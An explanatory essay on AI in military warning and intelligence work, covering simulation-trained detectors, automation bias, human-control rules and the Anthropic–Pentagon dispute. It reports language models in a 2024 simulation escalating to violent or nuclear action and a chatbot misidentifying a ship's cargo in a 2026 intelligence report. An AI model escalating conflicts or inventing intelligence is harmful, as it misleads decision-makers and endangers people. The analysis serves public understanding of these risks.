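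Simulated attacks can fill the gap in the training data, but only with what their designers imagine. If every attack in the training data comes from a simulator and every harmless event from a real sensor, the program may learn to tell simulations from real data. It could then score almost perfectly in tests but miss a real attack, or treat stray test data as one. Rare harmless events cause a similar problem, since a program that had not been trained on the kind of reflected sunlight behind the 1983 alarm might also have mistaken it for missiles.

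The objection is therefore strongest against letting a trained program make the final decision. A program that only gave officers reasons to doubt a warning could not start a false alarm. It could still lead them to dismiss a correct warning, so its designers would need some evidence about missed attacks even for this limited use.

Language models that advise leaders would raise different problems. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The results suggest that such models may behave unexpectedly, but they can't be used to estimate how often a military system would recommend war, because the countries were imaginary and the models had no special training for the role.

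### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four anonymous sources told CNN that American forces had moved towards intercepting the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it and that military aircraft were already in the air.

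An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

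One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second claim is hard to assess because nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not comment. Business Today says the analyst was in Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, but other accounts say only that the information about the cargo came from there.

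The error was in analysis, and no automatic weapon took part. People both ordered and stopped the operation. The case is still relevant to warning systems because the second use of AI removed a clue to the error. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the finished document as the kind that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable. In June 1980, faulty NORAD equipment similarly put random numbers into the format of a genuine attack warning.

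A single case cannot show whether AI makes such errors more common, since human analysts also misidentify cargo. One source said chatbots had invented information elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how often.

### People who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially prone to it, and some officials said AI had put analysts under pressure to work faster.

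A more accurate machine can make the problem worse. The table is calculated for 10,000 reports, assuming that a reviewer finds 90 per cent of the errors in reports he checks against their sources and none in those he accepts without checking.

| Reports with an error | Reports accepted unchecked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 10 |
| 1% | Half | 55 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 18 |

The machine in the last row makes one-fifth as many errors as the one in the first row, but nearly twice as many errors get past the reviewer because the reviewer has come to trust it. Speed has a similar effect. If AI halves the error rate but analysts produce three times as many reports, the number of wrong reports rises by half, and each reviewer has less time to find them.

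Managers can counter automation bias by planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers find. This works for routine reports but is harder in a missile-warning centre, where planted errors are false alarms and test data has already caused a real alert.

Checks also fail without AI. During the war with Iran, an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that no one had acted on a note from an intelligence analyst and that military systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people familiar with the case blame human error. Better software might have linked the note to the target list. But the military was also selecting more targets, and much faster, than in earlier wars, which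 leaves less time to look for such notes.

### Rules on human control

American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before use, with an exception for supervised systems that defend ships and bases against fast attacks. The directive also calls for realistic testing, and for new tests when the system changes, including through machine learning. The new tests address the problem that earlier results may no longer apply after retraining, but the directive does not specify how much new evidence is enough.

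The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover the warnings that inform that decision, so a president who ordered a launch after a false alarm from a trained program would still meet its terms.

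No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to their use. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks on them. Separate negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons work by consensus, so one country can block a binding rule. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance with such a rule, because the same weapon can often run with or without human approval, depending on its software.

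Some governments may automate even if they doubt the machine. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz tested another motive in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, though it was not consistent across the studies, that people took a nuclear threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out. A government that wants to frighten an opponent could therefore see the loss of human control as an advantage.

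### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to spread AI quickly through the American armed forces. The military was already using Anthropic's Claude models, but Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI, according to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026).

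Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that these might one day be important for defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement but that its suppliers must allow every lawful use. OpenAI said its own agreement preserved human responsibility for the use of force, but that does not establish how often the model would make mistakes.

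Neither side published a failure rate for any weapon. Anthropic has tested its models more than any customer has, which gives its doubts some weight. But it has not shown how the models would perform in a particular weapon, and its statement is only about general-purpose models. A small program trained only to recognise incoming missiles could be more reliable or fail for different reasons, so it would need its own tests.

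The dispute also showed how hard it can be to withdraw a component once people depend on it. President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools, and within hours American forces used them in a major air attack on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the ban as brief. An armed force that found a dangerous fault in a trained program might likewise have to keep using it while engineers trained and tested a replacement.
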